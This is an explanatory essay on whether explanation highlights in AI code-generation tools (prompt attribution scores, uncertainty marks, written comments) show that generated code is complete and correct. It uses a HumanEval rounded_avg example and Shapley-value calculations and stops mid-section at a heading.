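# Explanation highlights in code generation as evidence of complete and correct output

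## What the highlights show and what a developer has to judge

Explanation highlights are marks that a code-generation tool adds to a developer's prompt, or to the generated code, to help show how the code was produced. Some tools colour the parts of the prompt that most influenced the code. Others shade code that is likely to be wrong, or attach a written explanation. Developers see these displays while deciding whether to accept code they did not write. The most important question at that moment is whether the code does everything the prompt asked for and does it correctly. Researchers disagree about how much the displays help answer it.

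### How a model turns a prompt into code

A large language model is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to compute, for any given text, how probable each possible next token is. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. To write code, the model picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, computes the probabilities afresh and picks again, until the program is finished. Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, write the probability of a whole program T, made of the tokens t₁ to tₙ, given the requirements R in the prompt, as a product:

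P(T | R) = P(t₁ | R) × P(t₂ | t₁, R) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁, R)

Each token depends on the prompt and on all the code before it. The product of the token probabilities has no separate term for each requirement, and no step in generation compares the finished program with the prompt. Many current tools run the code and feed the results back to the model, but the model still generates each new attempt token by token. So the program can omit a requirement without any error message. Tambon and colleagues count omitted requirements, partly implemented features and misread intentions among the common failures of generated code.

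The developer therefore has to judge whether the code is complete, meaning that it addresses every requirement, and whether it is correct, meaning that what it does for each requirement is right. A requirement is one thing the prompt asks the code to do, such as obey a constraint or handle an edge case (an unusual input that needs its own rule).

A single line of code can be both incomplete and incorrect. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) gives the example of a function that should report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some threshold. A model has written an assertion for it, a line that raises an error if a stated condition is false. The assertion is incomplete because it checks the function's answer only when that answer is "True", so it doesn't catch a wrong "False". It is also incorrect because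 it compares only numbers with different values, when it should compare numbers in different positions. Given the list 3, 3, 9 and a threshold of 1, it would reject the right answer, "True", because it never compares the two threes. A developer who looked only for missing cases would miss this second error.

### The rounded_avg problem

One small function is enough to follow the whole subject through. It comes from HumanEval, a collection of 164 handwritten Python problems that OpenAI released for measuring code-generating models. Each problem has a function signature (the name and inputs), a docstring that describes the task in English, a reference solution and several unit tests, which call the function and compare its result with the expected one. Problem 103, rounded_avg, takes two positive integers n and m. Tambon and colleagues divide its description into three requirements:

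1. average the integers from n through m;
2. round the average to the nearest integer and convert it to binary;
3. return −1 if n is greater than m.

They then ask the reader to consider a faulty program of the kind a model might write from this description. With the variables renamed and the last step spread over two lines, it looks like this:

```python
def rounded_avg(n, m):
    total = 0
    for number in range(n, m + 1):
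        total = total + number
    count = m - n + 1
    return bin(round(total / count))
```

The code averages the integers from n to m, rounds the result and converts it to binary, but it has no branch for the case where n is greater than m. This is an error of omission, so the developer has no wrong line to find. Two tests with ordinary inputs pass. The numbers from 1 to 5 average 3, which Python writes in binary as 0b11, and the numbers from 7 to 13 average 10, or 0b1010.

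| Call | What it exercises | Expected | Result from the faulty version |
|---|---|---|---|
| rounded_avg(1, 5) | averaging, rounding, conversion | "0b11" | "0b11" |
| rounded_avg(7, 13) | averaging, rounding, conversion | "0b1010" | "0b1010" |
| rounded_avg(7, 5) | the −1 rule | −1 | "0b0" |

The last row shows how quiet the fault is. With n at 7 and m at 5 the loop has nothing to add, the sum stays at zero, the divisor comes to −1, and the function returns a well-formed binary zero. (With 7 and 6 the divisor would be zero and the program would crash, so a developer who happened to try that pair would at least see that something was amiss.)

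Statement coverage, a common measure of how thoroughly tests exercise a program, would not reveal this fault either. As Tufano, Chandel and colleagues (2023) explain in *Predicting Code Coverage without Execution*, it counts the statements that execute when a test runs. Each of the two ordinary tests alone executes every line of the faulty version, giving 100 per cent coverage. The reference solution, which Tufano and colleagues print, opens with a check that returns −1 if m is smaller than n. The same two tests do not execute the line that returns −1, so a coverage report for that program would mark it as untested. A report can show an untested branch only if the branch exists. The call with 7 and 5 would catch the faulty version, but it executes no line that the other tests missed, so it looks redundant by the usual coverage criteria. Tambon and colleagues give this reason for measuring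 tests against the requirements in the prompt instead.

The rounding requirement shows the opposite case, in which the code addresses a requirement but gets it wrong. The average of the consecutive integers from n to m is (n + m)/2, so it ends in one half whenever n + m is odd, and the result then depends on whether the code rounds a half up or down. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), which looks for wrong answer labels in benchmarks, discusses two Rust versions of rounded_avg that differ only in this step. One divides n + m by two and drops the remainder, which rounds a half down. The other adds one before dividing, which rounds a half up. The paper calls the first version a bug and the second correct.

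The original Python problem makes even that verdict doubtful. Its docstring includes an example, missing from the shorter task statement, in which the average of 20 and 33 is 26.5 and the answer is 0b11010, or 26. Rounding halves up would give 27. Rounding them down does not fit either, because one test expects 706 for the numbers from 560 to 851, whose average is 705.5. Python's own rounding function, which the reference solution uses, produces both results because it rounds halves to the nearest even number. The phrase "nearest integer" does not specify how to round halves, so a developer could find the rounding step in any of these programs, mark the requirement as addressed, and still be wrong about the answers.

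### Three kinds of display

A **prompt highlight** colours parts of the prompt according to their attribution scores, which are computed measures of how much the generated code depends on each part. Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, built one such tool, FeatureSHAP. It splits the prompt into meaningful phrases, leaves phrases out, and compares the code the model then writes with the code it wrote originally. From these comparisons it calculates each phrase's share of the total influence, and it shows larger shares in darker green. In one of their examples, two phrases that describe the function's core behaviour together hold more than 78 per cent of the total. A hypothetical highlight for rounded_avg might show dark green on the sentence about averaging, medium green on the one about rounding, and hardly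 any colour on the −1 rule. The scores use no test results or reference solution. Vitale and colleagues ran no tests on the generated code because they treat explaining an output as separate from whether it is correct.

An **uncertainty highlight** marks the parts of generated code that are likely to be wrong or to need editing. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compares two numbers that can determine what gets highlighted. One is the generation probability, the probability the model gave a token when picking it, which is a by-product of writing the code. The other is the likelihood that a programmer would change or delete the token, which has to be estimated from people's edits. Vasconcelos and colleagues had nine programmers correct completions from Codex, an OpenAI code model, with the help of unit tests. Six people worked on each task,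 and a token's score was the fraction of them who edited it. These scores cover only the completions in the study, so a general tool would need a model that learns from logs of programmers' edits.

Highlights based on the two numbers can mark different places in the same code. In an illustration from the study, a completion contains "1" where it needs "-1". The edit-based highlight marks that error, while the highlight based on generation probability marks the function's name, which needs no change. The name got a low probability only because many other names would have worked. The same could happen to the variable name "total" in rounded_avg, since "summation" would have worked equally well.

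A **written explanation** describes in ordinary language what the code, or a check on the code, does. A language model generates such an explanation token by token, as it does the code. The explanation is not based on a score, and nothing links it to the program's behaviour unless a further step compares the two texts. Kaufman and Murali sort comments on assertions by how closely the comments match the assertions' logic. One of their functions returns the elements that two lists share, sorted and without duplicates, and a correct assertion checks for all of this. An exact comment describes the same conditions as the assertion, while an under-specified one omits the condition that the elements be unique. An over-specified comment adds a condition that the assertion does not contain, that each element appear exactly once in both lists. An incorrect comment both adds and omits conditions. All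 four are fluent one-sentence descriptions, so a reader has to check the assertion to tell them apart.

The same mismatch could also occur with rounded_avg. A comment such as "Returns the rounded average in binary, or −1 if n exceeds m" would fit the prompt but misdescribe the faulty code.

Any of these displays can become a coverage cue, meaning a display that a developer may read as showing which requirements the code deals with. Even a faithful display may not justify that reading, because faithfulness is only the degree to which an explanation matches what actually drove the model's output. A prompt highlight could be entirely faithful even though the program is wrong, if the highlighted words shaped that program.

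### What a developer may infer from a coloured prompt

Prompt highlights suggest conclusions about requirements more directly than the other displays do, because they colour the text of the requirements. Vitale and colleagues showed FeatureSHAP's output to 37 people who program with language models, nearly half of them doctoral students, and collected their comments. Three inferences recur in the comments and the paper's discussion.

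A developer who takes highlighted to mean implemented will assume that the code rounds if the sentence about rounding is dark green. One participant wrote that the highlighting "clearly maps requirements to code sections", although it colours only the prompt. Another asked for a link between each phrase and its piece of code.

If the −1 rule has almost no colour, a developer may conclude that the model ignored it and that the code probably lacks it. One participant planned to rewrite a prompt because the part about regular expressions (a notation for text patterns) received less emphasis. Vitale and colleagues also describe a second reading, in which the model met the requirement anyway and would have written the same code if the prompt had never mentioned it.

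A developer who takes highlights spread over the whole prompt to mean complete code is reasoning that nothing is missing from the program because every requirement has some colour. One comment says the highlighting shows whether the model "tackled all the requirements in the prompt".

A developer who acts on any of these inferences without looking at the code risks overreliance, which means accepting incorrect AI output or a tool's incorrect cue about it. One participant worried about accepting code by mistake because it handled the highlighted parts well and ignored the rest. The safeguard is verification, or checking the code against the requirements by reading, running or testing it. For rounded_avg, calling the function with 7 and 5 could be enough, provided the developer still remembers the −1 rule.

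## Three views on how highlights should be used

Calling rounded_avg with 7 and 5 takes seconds, but a working prompt may contain dozens of requirements, and checking each one by hand would use up much of the time the model saved. Vitale and colleagues want highlights to serve as evidence that makes some of this checking unnecessary. Vasconcelos and colleagues want them to show programmers where to look. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld are more sceptical. Their theory of AI explanations implies that a highlight helps a developer decide whether to accept code only if it makes the code easier to check. None of these researchers claims that a highlight guarantees that code is correct.

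### Highlights as evidence

Vitale and colleagues describe a dilemma in which accepting generated code unchecked gives a developer the full gain in speed but also the full risk, while rechecking everything loses the gain. Past experience with the model doesn't settle how much to check, because the same prompt can produce different code the next time. They conjecture that the best course is "evidence-based trust", in which each output comes with easy-to-check evidence of how far the developer can trust it and its parts.

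According to Vitale and colleagues, prompt highlights suit this role if the coloured units match the way developers think. Scores for single tokens scatter colour over fragments of words. A score for the whole phrase about returning −1 concerns a rule that the developer wrote and can look for in the code. A score near zero narrows the question to one requirement, though it doesn't prove that the code lacks the rule. They suggest that developers could define the units themselves, for instance by separating setup, core logic and edge-case rules.

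They also think the scores are useful before a developer accepts any output. If two of five phrases in the prompt have nearly all the influence and one of them is badly worded, the developer knows to rewrite that one first.

Vitale and colleagues describe explanations as "decision aids, not as decision replacements", and they say that developers must still check the code themselves to be sure it is complete. An unexpected highlight may still be useful, because it gives the developer a reason to reread the prompt or the code.

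An attribution score is evidence about which phrases shaped the code. Resolving the dilemma requires evidence about whether the code deserves trust, and someone still has to show that attribution scores bear on that question.

### Highlights as a guide to attention

Vasconcelos and colleagues compare uncertainty highlights to a spellchecker's marks, which draw a writer's attention to the words that most need a second look. On this view, highlights should fall where the programmer has work to do, so the researchers favour highlights based on likely edits over those based on generation probability. A model can give a wrong token a high probability when the wrong code is fluent and resembles much other code, so probability-based highlights can miss errors and can also mark harmless names.

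Such marks have to meet only a low standard. A programmer can use one without knowing why the model wrote the token, and dismissing a false alarm may take only a glance. Edit-based marks also don't depend on any account of the model's reasons, so doubts about the faithfulness of attribution scores don't apply to them.

Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that highlights cannot mark code the model never wrote. Their scoring rule counts a token as edited only if a programmer changed, deleted or commented out at least one of its characters. A programmer who fixes the faulty rounded_avg by inserting a check for n greater than m above the loop therefore edits none of the existing tokens. If everyone fixed it that way, every token would score zero and nothing in the function would be highlighted.

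Edit-based marks also depend on programmers noticing errors. If programmers habitually overlook some kind of mistake, they leave no edits from which a tool could learn to mark it. The edits they do make include changes of taste, such as renaming a variable, as well as repairs.

Several programmers told Vasconcelos and colleagues that they took the absence of highlights as a sign that the code was correct. The researchers therefore warn that highlighting may only shift automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough scrutiny, from the code to the highlights. They suggest explaining this limit when programmers first use the tool. They also suggest putting notes in the margin where something is probably missing, like the symbols code editors use to show breakpoints (lines where a program should pause). To place these notes, a tool would need a way to predict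 omissions, which scores for existing tokens don't provide.

### Only verification is evidence

Fok and Weld (2023) consider cases in which an AI makes a recommendation, perhaps with an explanation, and a person makes the final decision. They judge success by whether the person and the AI together do better than either would alone, which is known as complementary performance. *In Search of Verifiability* argues that an explanation contributes to this only to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommendation.

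In their central example, an AI reports that a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. Given only this report, a person can believe it, ignore it or solve the maze, and none of these makes the person and the AI together perform better than the stronger of the two alone. If the AI also draws the route, the person can check whether it crosses a wall. The person then keeps the answers that pass this check and solves only the mazes the AI got wrong. This way, the pair can outperform the person alone even if the AI is less accurate than the person.

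Fok and Weld liken the drawn route to a certificate for an NP-complete problem. Nobody knows a fast general method for solving such problems, but a proposed solution is quick to check. One example is deciding whether three colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match. Finding a colouring may take an exponentially long search, while checking one only requires looking at each link once.

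Most AI explanations, unlike the drawn route, describe how the AI arrived at its answer. Fok and Weld illustrate this with a film review that begins by praising the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. A system that wrongly labels the review positive can highlight the praise, and the highlight may faithfully show what the system relied on. A reader who looks only at the highlighted words still can't tell that the label is wrong. Highlights can be enough to verify an answer in other tasks. If the question is where Albert Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source settles it.

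Fok and Weld grant that an account of the AI's process can sometimes expose a bad answer. For example, a diagnosis of lung cancer that rests on a blemish outside the lung should worry any doctor. But Fok and Weld think this seldom helps, because an AI can be wrong for a plausible reason, as with the film review, or right for a bad reason, which may lead a person to reject a correct answer. Even a person who avoids that mistake has to solve the problem from scratch, so the explanation saves no time.

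Fok and Weld therefore think faithfulness matters little in a single decision. A justification made up after the fact would do if it let the person check the answer. The weights of a large linear model describe its workings exactly, but nobody could verify a decision by reading them. Fok and Weld do accept that faithful explanations may teach people over time what an AI is good at.

Verification can also be partial. They expect that a drawing of 90 per cent of the route would still save enough effort to be worth having. Some checks work in only one direction, since a route that runs through a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no route. The check must also fit the question. They conjecture that a drawing of the route to the recommended exit would hardly help someone decide which of three exits is nearest, whereas drawings of the shortest routes to all three would help.

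The question of whether generated code is complete resembles the maze with three exits, although Fok and Weld don't discuss generated code. A developer can't establish that the code addresses every requirement by confirming one or two. A prompt highlight covers the whole prompt, but it shows what influenced the code, and the developer needs to check whether the code meets the requirements. The call with 7 and 5 provides a check, because it exposes the missing −1 rule. This check is also one-sided, since a right answer to that call wouldn't show whether the code handles other inputs correctly.

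A person can verify code only if they can also recognise a right answer. Fok and Weld borrow a distinction from the psychology of group decisions between problems with a demonstrably correct answer, such as puzzles, and matters of judgement. Most of rounded_avg has a demonstrably correct answer, but how it should round halves is a matter of judgement, because "nearest integer" doesn't specify this and no check can settle it.

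None of this means that a developer must verify every line. Overreliance is judged by whether the AI's recommendation turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld call this standard outcome-graded and object that nobody can apply it until the outcome is known. They prefer a strategy-graded standard, under which accepting a recommendation is appropriate when the AI is likely to do better than the person. People can refine such a strategy by learning where a system fails, as photographers learn to override automatic exposure in snow. A developer who has learned that a model tends to omit rules about special return values could check those rules every time and accept routine code more readily, without any highlight.

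Fok and Weld support their theory with a survey of earlier experiments, none of which involved programming. When an explanation let the person check the AI's answer, the person and AI together did better than either alone. When it didn't, they generally didn't, except in a few cases where showing only the AI's recommendation and confidence score also produced a gain. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results were public, so the pattern illustrates the theory more than it tests it.

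They also limit the claim to single decisions and exclude uses such as debugging or auditing a model. One of the main uses that Vitale and colleagues propose is rewriting a prompt when one phrase had little influence. This is closer to debugging than to accepting or rejecting code, so the objection does not apply to it.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) replies directly, using decision theory to analyse explanations. It argues that verifiability is the same as usefulness only when an explanation directly reveals the state of the world that determines the right decision. Less direct signals can be more useful if they help people make better use of what they already know. For example, people can't use a general summary of a model's accuracy to verify any one answer, but it can lead them to rely on their own information when the model is unreliable.

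The reply offers the best theoretical defence of Vitale and colleagues. A developer knows things that the tool doesn't, including what the prompt was supposed to mean. A nearly colourless −1 rule doesn't show what the function returns, but it might remind the developer that the rule exists and lead them to call the function with 7 and 5. However, the same paper reports that experiments, and a meta-analysis that pools them, find little evidence that explanations improve decisions.

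### Where the views part

Vitale and colleagues care most about whether highlights match what the model used. They concede that they can't claim their scores reflect the model's internal decision process, and that the model may not process the prompt in the phrases their tool divides it into. For future work, they propose altering phrases, or the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing the prompt), to see whether the output changes as the scores predict. Their case would be stronger if it did, and weaker if harmless rewording of the prompt changed the scores. Neither result would affect Fok and Weld's argument, because a highlight that matches what the model used still doesn't show whether the code is correct.

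None of these researchers outright infers implementation from influence, although some of the developers who commented on FeatureSHAP did. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that in the natural sciences, a reliable model and a faithful explanation of that model do not together justify a claim about how the phenomenon itself works. By analogy, a capable code model and a faithful highlight wouldn't together justify concluding that the −1 rule is in the program.

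Highlight scores could still correlate with whether the code meets each requirement. Researchers could test this by writing separate tests for each requirement and comparing the code's pass rates when the requirement's score is high and when it is low. If high scores went with passing tests, Vitale and colleagues could claim more than they do now, and a developer who follows Fok and Weld's strategy-graded standard would have a reason to consult the colours. If there were no correlation, highlights would be useful mainly for revising prompts.

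Whether people neglect unmarked code matters most for the view of Vasconcelos and colleagues, because highlights that draw attention to some code take it away from the rest. Comparing developers who see highlights with developers who see none would test this. If developers without highlights find more of the faults in the unmarked code, then highlights lead people to miss faults, and defenders of highlights would have to weigh those against the faults that highlights help people find. If both groups miss such faults equally often, the warning about shifted bias is much weaker.

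Participants in the FeatureSHAP survey said that the highlights would help them decide. Fok and Weld would not find this convincing evidence that explanations improve judgement, because explanations can raise people's confidence and their opinion of a tool without improving their decisions. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024) likewise write that explanations have rarely brought the expected gains from combining people with AI.

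A fair trial would ask developers to accept or reject a mix of correct and faulty programs, with and without highlights. If highlights raised acceptance of both, they would be persuading developers without helping them tell correct programs from faulty ones. If developers accepted more of the correct programs and fewer of the faulty ones, that would be evidence against Fok and Weld's view, provided that the highlights gave no way to check the code and worked better than a plain confidence score.

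The remaining dispute is over whether better design would help reviewers. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that a reviewer can seem ineffective because the interface hid the evidence needed for a judgement. Vasconcelos and colleagues' margin notes rest on a similar hope that better design will help. Fok and Weld are less hopeful because they believe most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation looks like. They do see promise in cognitive forcing, which means making people think before they accept a recommendation. One version presents evidence for and against several options and recommends none. Cognitive forcing takes more time and effort, but explanations that are easy to check might reduce both.

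If a redesigned display led developers to catch missing requirements without giving them a new way to check the code, that would support the designers' view. Fok and Weld's account would explain the result if the only displays that helped were those with a built-in check, such as a test result beside each requirement.

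## How prompt highlights are computed and whether they match what the model used

Vitale and colleagues' case for prompt highlights holds only if the attribution scores match what the model used. FeatureSHAP deletes parts of the prompt and only compares the resulting code with the original code, so it works even for a commercial model that outsiders can only query. The scores therefore depend heavily on how the tool divides the prompt, which parts it deletes together and how it compares two programs.

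### From phrases to scores

FeatureSHAP first splits the prompt into segments. For code generation, Vitale and colleagues use another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to do the splitting, and they give it three examples of docstrings split by people. The model must copy the text unchanged, and the tool checks that the segments, joined in order, reproduce the original exactly.

A segment may contain no requirement or more than one. One of the example docstrings, about searching JSON files, has nine segments. Two of them, "Note that:" and "The function should output with:", contain no requirement by themselves. Another covers two edge cases, a folder without JSON files and a folder in which no file contains the search string. Its single score can't distinguish between them.

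The tool then deletes one or more segments, joins the rest and sends the shortened prompt to the model, which writes the function again. Vitale and colleagues had the models pick the most probable token at every step so that differences in the code would come from the prompt rather than chance, though they concede that this removes only part of the random variation.

FeatureSHAP compares the new code with the original using CodeBLEU, a similarity measure that combines the overlap between short runs of tokens with how similar the programs are in grammatical structure and data flow (which values feed into which variables). Identical programs score 1 and completely different ones score 0. Researchers usually use CodeBLEU to compare generated code with a reference solution. Here the reference is the model's own first answer, right or wrong, so a highlight for the faulty rounded_avg would explain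 the faulty program.

The last step turns these similarities into one score per segment. FeatureSHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the members of a team. Let n be the number of segments, and let v(S) be the similarity between the original code and the code that the model writes from only the segments in a set S. The score of segment i is

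φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i. The second bracket is the gain in similarity when segment i joins the segments in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible orders of the segments in which exactly the members of S come before i. The score is therefore the average gain from adding segment i, taken over all the orders in which one could build up the prompt.

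The three requirements of rounded_avg can serve as the segments. Suppose the model included the −1 branch this time, and deleting segments gave the similarities below (the numbers are invented).

| Segments in the prompt | Similarity to the original code |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| 1 (averaging) | 0.5 |
| 2 (rounding and conversion) | 0.3 |
| 3 (the −1 rule) | 0.1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.9 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.55 |
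| 2 and 3 | 0.35 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 |

Three segments have six possible orders. The −1 rule adds 0.1 in each of the two orders where it comes first, and 0.1 in each of the two where it comes last, the difference between 0.9 and 1. It adds 0.05 in each of the two where it comes second, after averaging or after rounding. Its score is the average of these six gains, 0.5 divided by 6, or 0.083. The same calculation gives 0.558 for averaging and 0.358 for rounding and conversion. Apart from rounding error, the scores add up to 1, the full gain in similarity between an empty prompt and the whole one.

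The −1 rule would get the palest colour because it accounts for only a line or two of code. Yet without that code the function gives a wrong answer, or crashes, whenever n is greater than m. CodeBLEU compares the text and structure of programs without running them. Conversely, if the model replaced its loop with a call to Python's built-in sum function, the similarity would fall even though every answer stayed the same. Vitale and colleagues acknowledge that CodeBLEU may not fully capture whether two programs behave alike.

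### Deleting one phrase at a time

The formula needs a similarity for every combination of segments, and each additional segment doubles the number of combinations. FeatureSHAP takes its shortcut from *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024), which scores single tokens or short strings. TokenSHAP always runs the prompts that lack exactly one token and adds a random sample of other combinations. The sample's size depends on a setting called the sampling ratio. At a ratio of 0, TokenSHAP runs only the prompts that lack one token.

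Vitale and colleagues report that they set the sampling ratio to 0 to limit computation. If the setting means the same in both tools, FeatureSHAP deleted one segment at a time and never tried the other combinations. But Vitale and colleagues also write that they excluded prompts with more than 12 segments because they calculated exact Shapley values. An exact calculation for 13 segments uses 8,192 combinations, but a ratio of 0 would require only 13 further generations, so there would be little need to exclude such a prompt. It is unclear from their description which procedure produced the published scores.

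The choice makes little difference in the invented example. Deleting averaging lowers the similarity from 1 to 0.35, deleting rounding lowers it to 0.55, and deleting the −1 rule lowers it to 0.9. Scaled to sum to 1, these drops of 0.65, 0.45 and 0.1 become 0.542, 0.375 and 0.083, which are close to the exact scores.

The two procedures give different results when a prompt contains the same information twice. Suppose the prompt also includes an example in which rounded_avg(7, 5) returns −1, and either the rule or the example is enough to make the model write the branch. Together they have the same effect as the rule alone had before the example was added.

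| Segment | Exact Shapley score | Score from deleting one segment at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.558 | 0.591 |
| Rounding and conversion | 0.358 | 0.409 |
| The −1 rule in words | 0.042 | 0 |
| The example that returns −1 | 0.042 | 0 |

The exact calculation gives each statement of the rule half of their shared influence. When the tool deletes one statement at a time, the other still produces the branch, so the code stays the same and both score zero. A developer would see no colour on either statement and might conclude that the model had ignored the rule, although the branch exists only because of it. Careful prompts are prone to this because they often include a requirement in words, an example of it and a hint of it in the function's name.

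TokenSHAP scores each token by the average similarity over the prompts that include it minus the average over the prompts that lack it, rather than using the drops directly. With the three original segments deleted one at a time, this gives 0.375 for averaging, 0.075 for rounding and −0.45 for the −1 rule. These scores add up to zero, so they need further adjustment before they can serve as percentages. Two simple adjustments are to subtract the lowest score from all of them or to replace negative scores with zero. Either would give the −1 rule a score of zero, even though deleting it changed the code. If FeatureSHAP inherited this arithmetic, a zero may mean only that a segment mattered less than the others.

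### Single tokens and minimal rationales

Segments are easier to read than single tokens, and deleting them can also give a better measure of whether a rule matters. If a tool deletes only the word "greater" from "return −1 if n is greater than m", the model can probably still produce the same branch from the remaining words. Every word of the rule could then get a low score even though the rule as a whole matters. Deleting the whole segment removes those clues, though others may remain elsewhere in the prompt.

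Another approach looks for the smallest set of tokens that is enough to produce a given piece of code. *On Explaining (Large) Language Models For Code Using Global Code-Based Explanations* (Palacio, Khati and colleagues, 2025) calls such a set a rationale and presents CodeQ, a method that finds one for each generated token. CodeQ starts with no context and repeatedly adds the earlier token that most raises the probability of the generated token, until the model predicts the same token as it did from the full text. This search may not find the smallest set, but trying every set would take too long. CodeQ then groups the chosen tokens into categories, such as conditions, punctuation or nouns in the description.

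A minimal rationale shows tokens that were sufficient for the model's prediction, but the model may have used more. When the prompt states the −1 rule both in words and in an example, the search might select tokens from the example and leave out the written rule because the example tokens were already sufficient. A developer would then see only the example highlighted, even though a tiny difference in probability could have determined which of the two was selected.

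Ordinary models learn from complete text and may behave erratically when given only a few disconnected tokens. Palacio and colleagues therefore first trained their model further on text with words missing at random. They used codeparrot-small, which has 110 million parameters and solves only 3.8 per cent of HumanEval problems on the first attempt. In one case, the rationale for the Python keyword "else" included "if" from the English part of the prompt, although one would expect an "if" from the code. The model often relied on indentation and punctuation. Results from such a small, weak model may not apply to current ones.

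Palacio and colleagues also ran a user study, in which 37 of the 86 people they approached gave usable answers about five Python completions and five Java tests. Of those 37, 84 per cent agreed that CodeQ could help interpret a model's output. For code completion, 78 per cent found the explanations informative, but 52 per cent found the diagrams easy to read and 54 per cent considered the explanations mostly reliable. When asked about predictions of any token, 38 per cent considered CodeQ reliable.

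Palacio and colleagues also asked participants to mark the tokens they thought were responsible for a prediction. They measured agreement with CodeQ by dividing the number of tokens in both selections by the number in either. The result was 0.074 for code completion and 0.306 for test generation. If a person and CodeQ each selected ten tokens, 0.074 would mean they had one or two in common.

Palacio and colleagues interpret this as a gap between human reasoning and the model's, but they state that they assume CodeQ identifies the model's reasons correctly. If it doesn't, the gap could be between the participants' reasoning and CodeQ's explanations. Close agreement wouldn't have shown that CodeQ was correct either, because people can agree with an explanation that doesn't match what the model did. For the same reason, the favourable ratings in the FeatureSHAP survey don't show that its explanations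 are accurate.

### What the noise tests establish

Vitale and colleagues tested faithfulness by adding irrelevant text to prompts and checking whether FeatureSHAP gave it a low score. They took prompts from BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 Python tasks, and inserted a nonsense sentence, such as one about zebras that navigate caves by sonar, at a random place in each. They kept a prompt only if the model wrote the same code, character for character, with and without the nonsense. For comparison, they also gave each segment a random score, scaled so that the scores added up to 1.

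A harder test replaced the nonsense with a segment from another task in the same collection, which looks like a real requirement but doesn't belong. It also added a stronger method for comparison, in which GPT-5-mini received the prompt, the code and the list of segments and assigned each segment a share of the influence. The table shows the irrelevant segment's average score in code generation, where lower is better.

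| Model | Nonsense: FeatureSHAP | Nonsense: random | Other task: FeatureSHAP | Other task: GPT-5-mini | Other task: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 0.011 | 0.168 | 0.009 | 0.028 | 0.157 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.021 | 0.161 | 0.018 | 0.022 | 0.170 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0.010 | 0.167 | 0.018 | 0.025 | 0.146 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.029 | 0.180 | 0.025 | 0.014 | 0.163 |

FeatureSHAP beat random scores by a wide margin everywhere, and for at least half the prompts it gave the irrelevant segment a score of exactly zero. It also did better than GPT-5-mini on the three Qwen models. On GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-5-mini had the lower average, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.868). Only 54 prompts remained in that comparison, so it could easily have missed a modest difference in either direction.

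These results look stronger than they are because of how Vitale and colleagues chose the test prompts. They kept a prompt with added nonsense only if the model wrote the same code for it as for the original prompt. Deleting the nonsense gives back the original prompt, so the similarity between the two outputs is 1 and the drop is zero. If FeatureSHAP deletes one segment at a time, the score for the nonsense depends only on this comparison, so a low score was almost certain in advance.

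The test is more informative with an exact Shapley calculation, which also compares prompts with several segments missing. In those prompts, the nonsense might still change the code. Only the comparison with all other segments present must be zero, and it has a weight of 1/n. The small positive averages in the table fit the exact calculation better, although leftover randomness in the models could also explain them.

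The selection also left out the most revealing cases, those in which the irrelevant sentence changed the code. Depending on the model, only 127 to 395 of the 1,140 tasks remained in the nonsense test, while the limit of 12 segments excluded only about 13 per cent. A single irrelevant sentence therefore apparently changed the code in most of the tasks, if only by a character. A faithful score should be above zero in those cases, because the sentence influenced the output. The test does not show whether FeatureSHAP's score would be above zero, or whether it would reflect how much the code changed.

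The test also doesn't show that influential segments get high scores. A method that gave the irrelevant segment zero and divided the rest equally among the real ones would beat FeatureSHAP in every row of the table without indicating which requirements shaped the code. Inserting an instruction with a known effect on the program, and checking that its score rises with the size of that effect, could rule out such a method. Vitale and colleagues checked the scores of only the irrelevant segments because they couldn't be sure of the true influence of the others, and they call low scores on noise "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for correct scores.

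GPT-5-mini's performance points to the same weakness. Vitale and colleagues argue that it can spot a misplaced segment from the wording alone, without measuring what the model being explained depended on. This is a good reason in principle to prefer FeatureSHAP. But if reading the text is enough to do nearly as well on the test, a good result is weak evidence that a method has found what the model depended on.

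Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested TokenSHAP without such a filter. They inserted random words into general prompts and compared the average importance of the real words with that of the inserted ones. The difference was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 for scores from a language model and 0.017 for random scores. Random scores should show no difference in the long run, so the 0.017 suggests how much of TokenSHAP's result could be chance. Without a filter, they also couldn't be sure that the inserted words had no influence.

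### Shares of an unknown total

FeatureSHAP's scores for each prompt add up to 1, which makes them hard to compare between prompts. A score of 0.10 is below average in a prompt with four segments and above average in one with twelve. Adding an influential requirement lowers the other segments' scores even if their effect on the code hasn't changed.

Scaling can also make a small influence look large. Suppose a prompt is so repetitive that deleting any one of its three segments barely changes the code, with drops of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. After scaling, the scores are 50, 25 and 25 per cent, so the developer sees dark green on a phrase whose removal would make almost no difference. Showing the unscaled drops as well would avoid this problem.

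Vitale and colleagues mention that correlated parts of the input also distort the scores. A docstring and a function signature often carry the same information, and Shapley values spread the credit between them. They also say that each score is relative to the other segments in that prompt, so reordering them or adding detail can shift the scores.

### Scores that answer different questions

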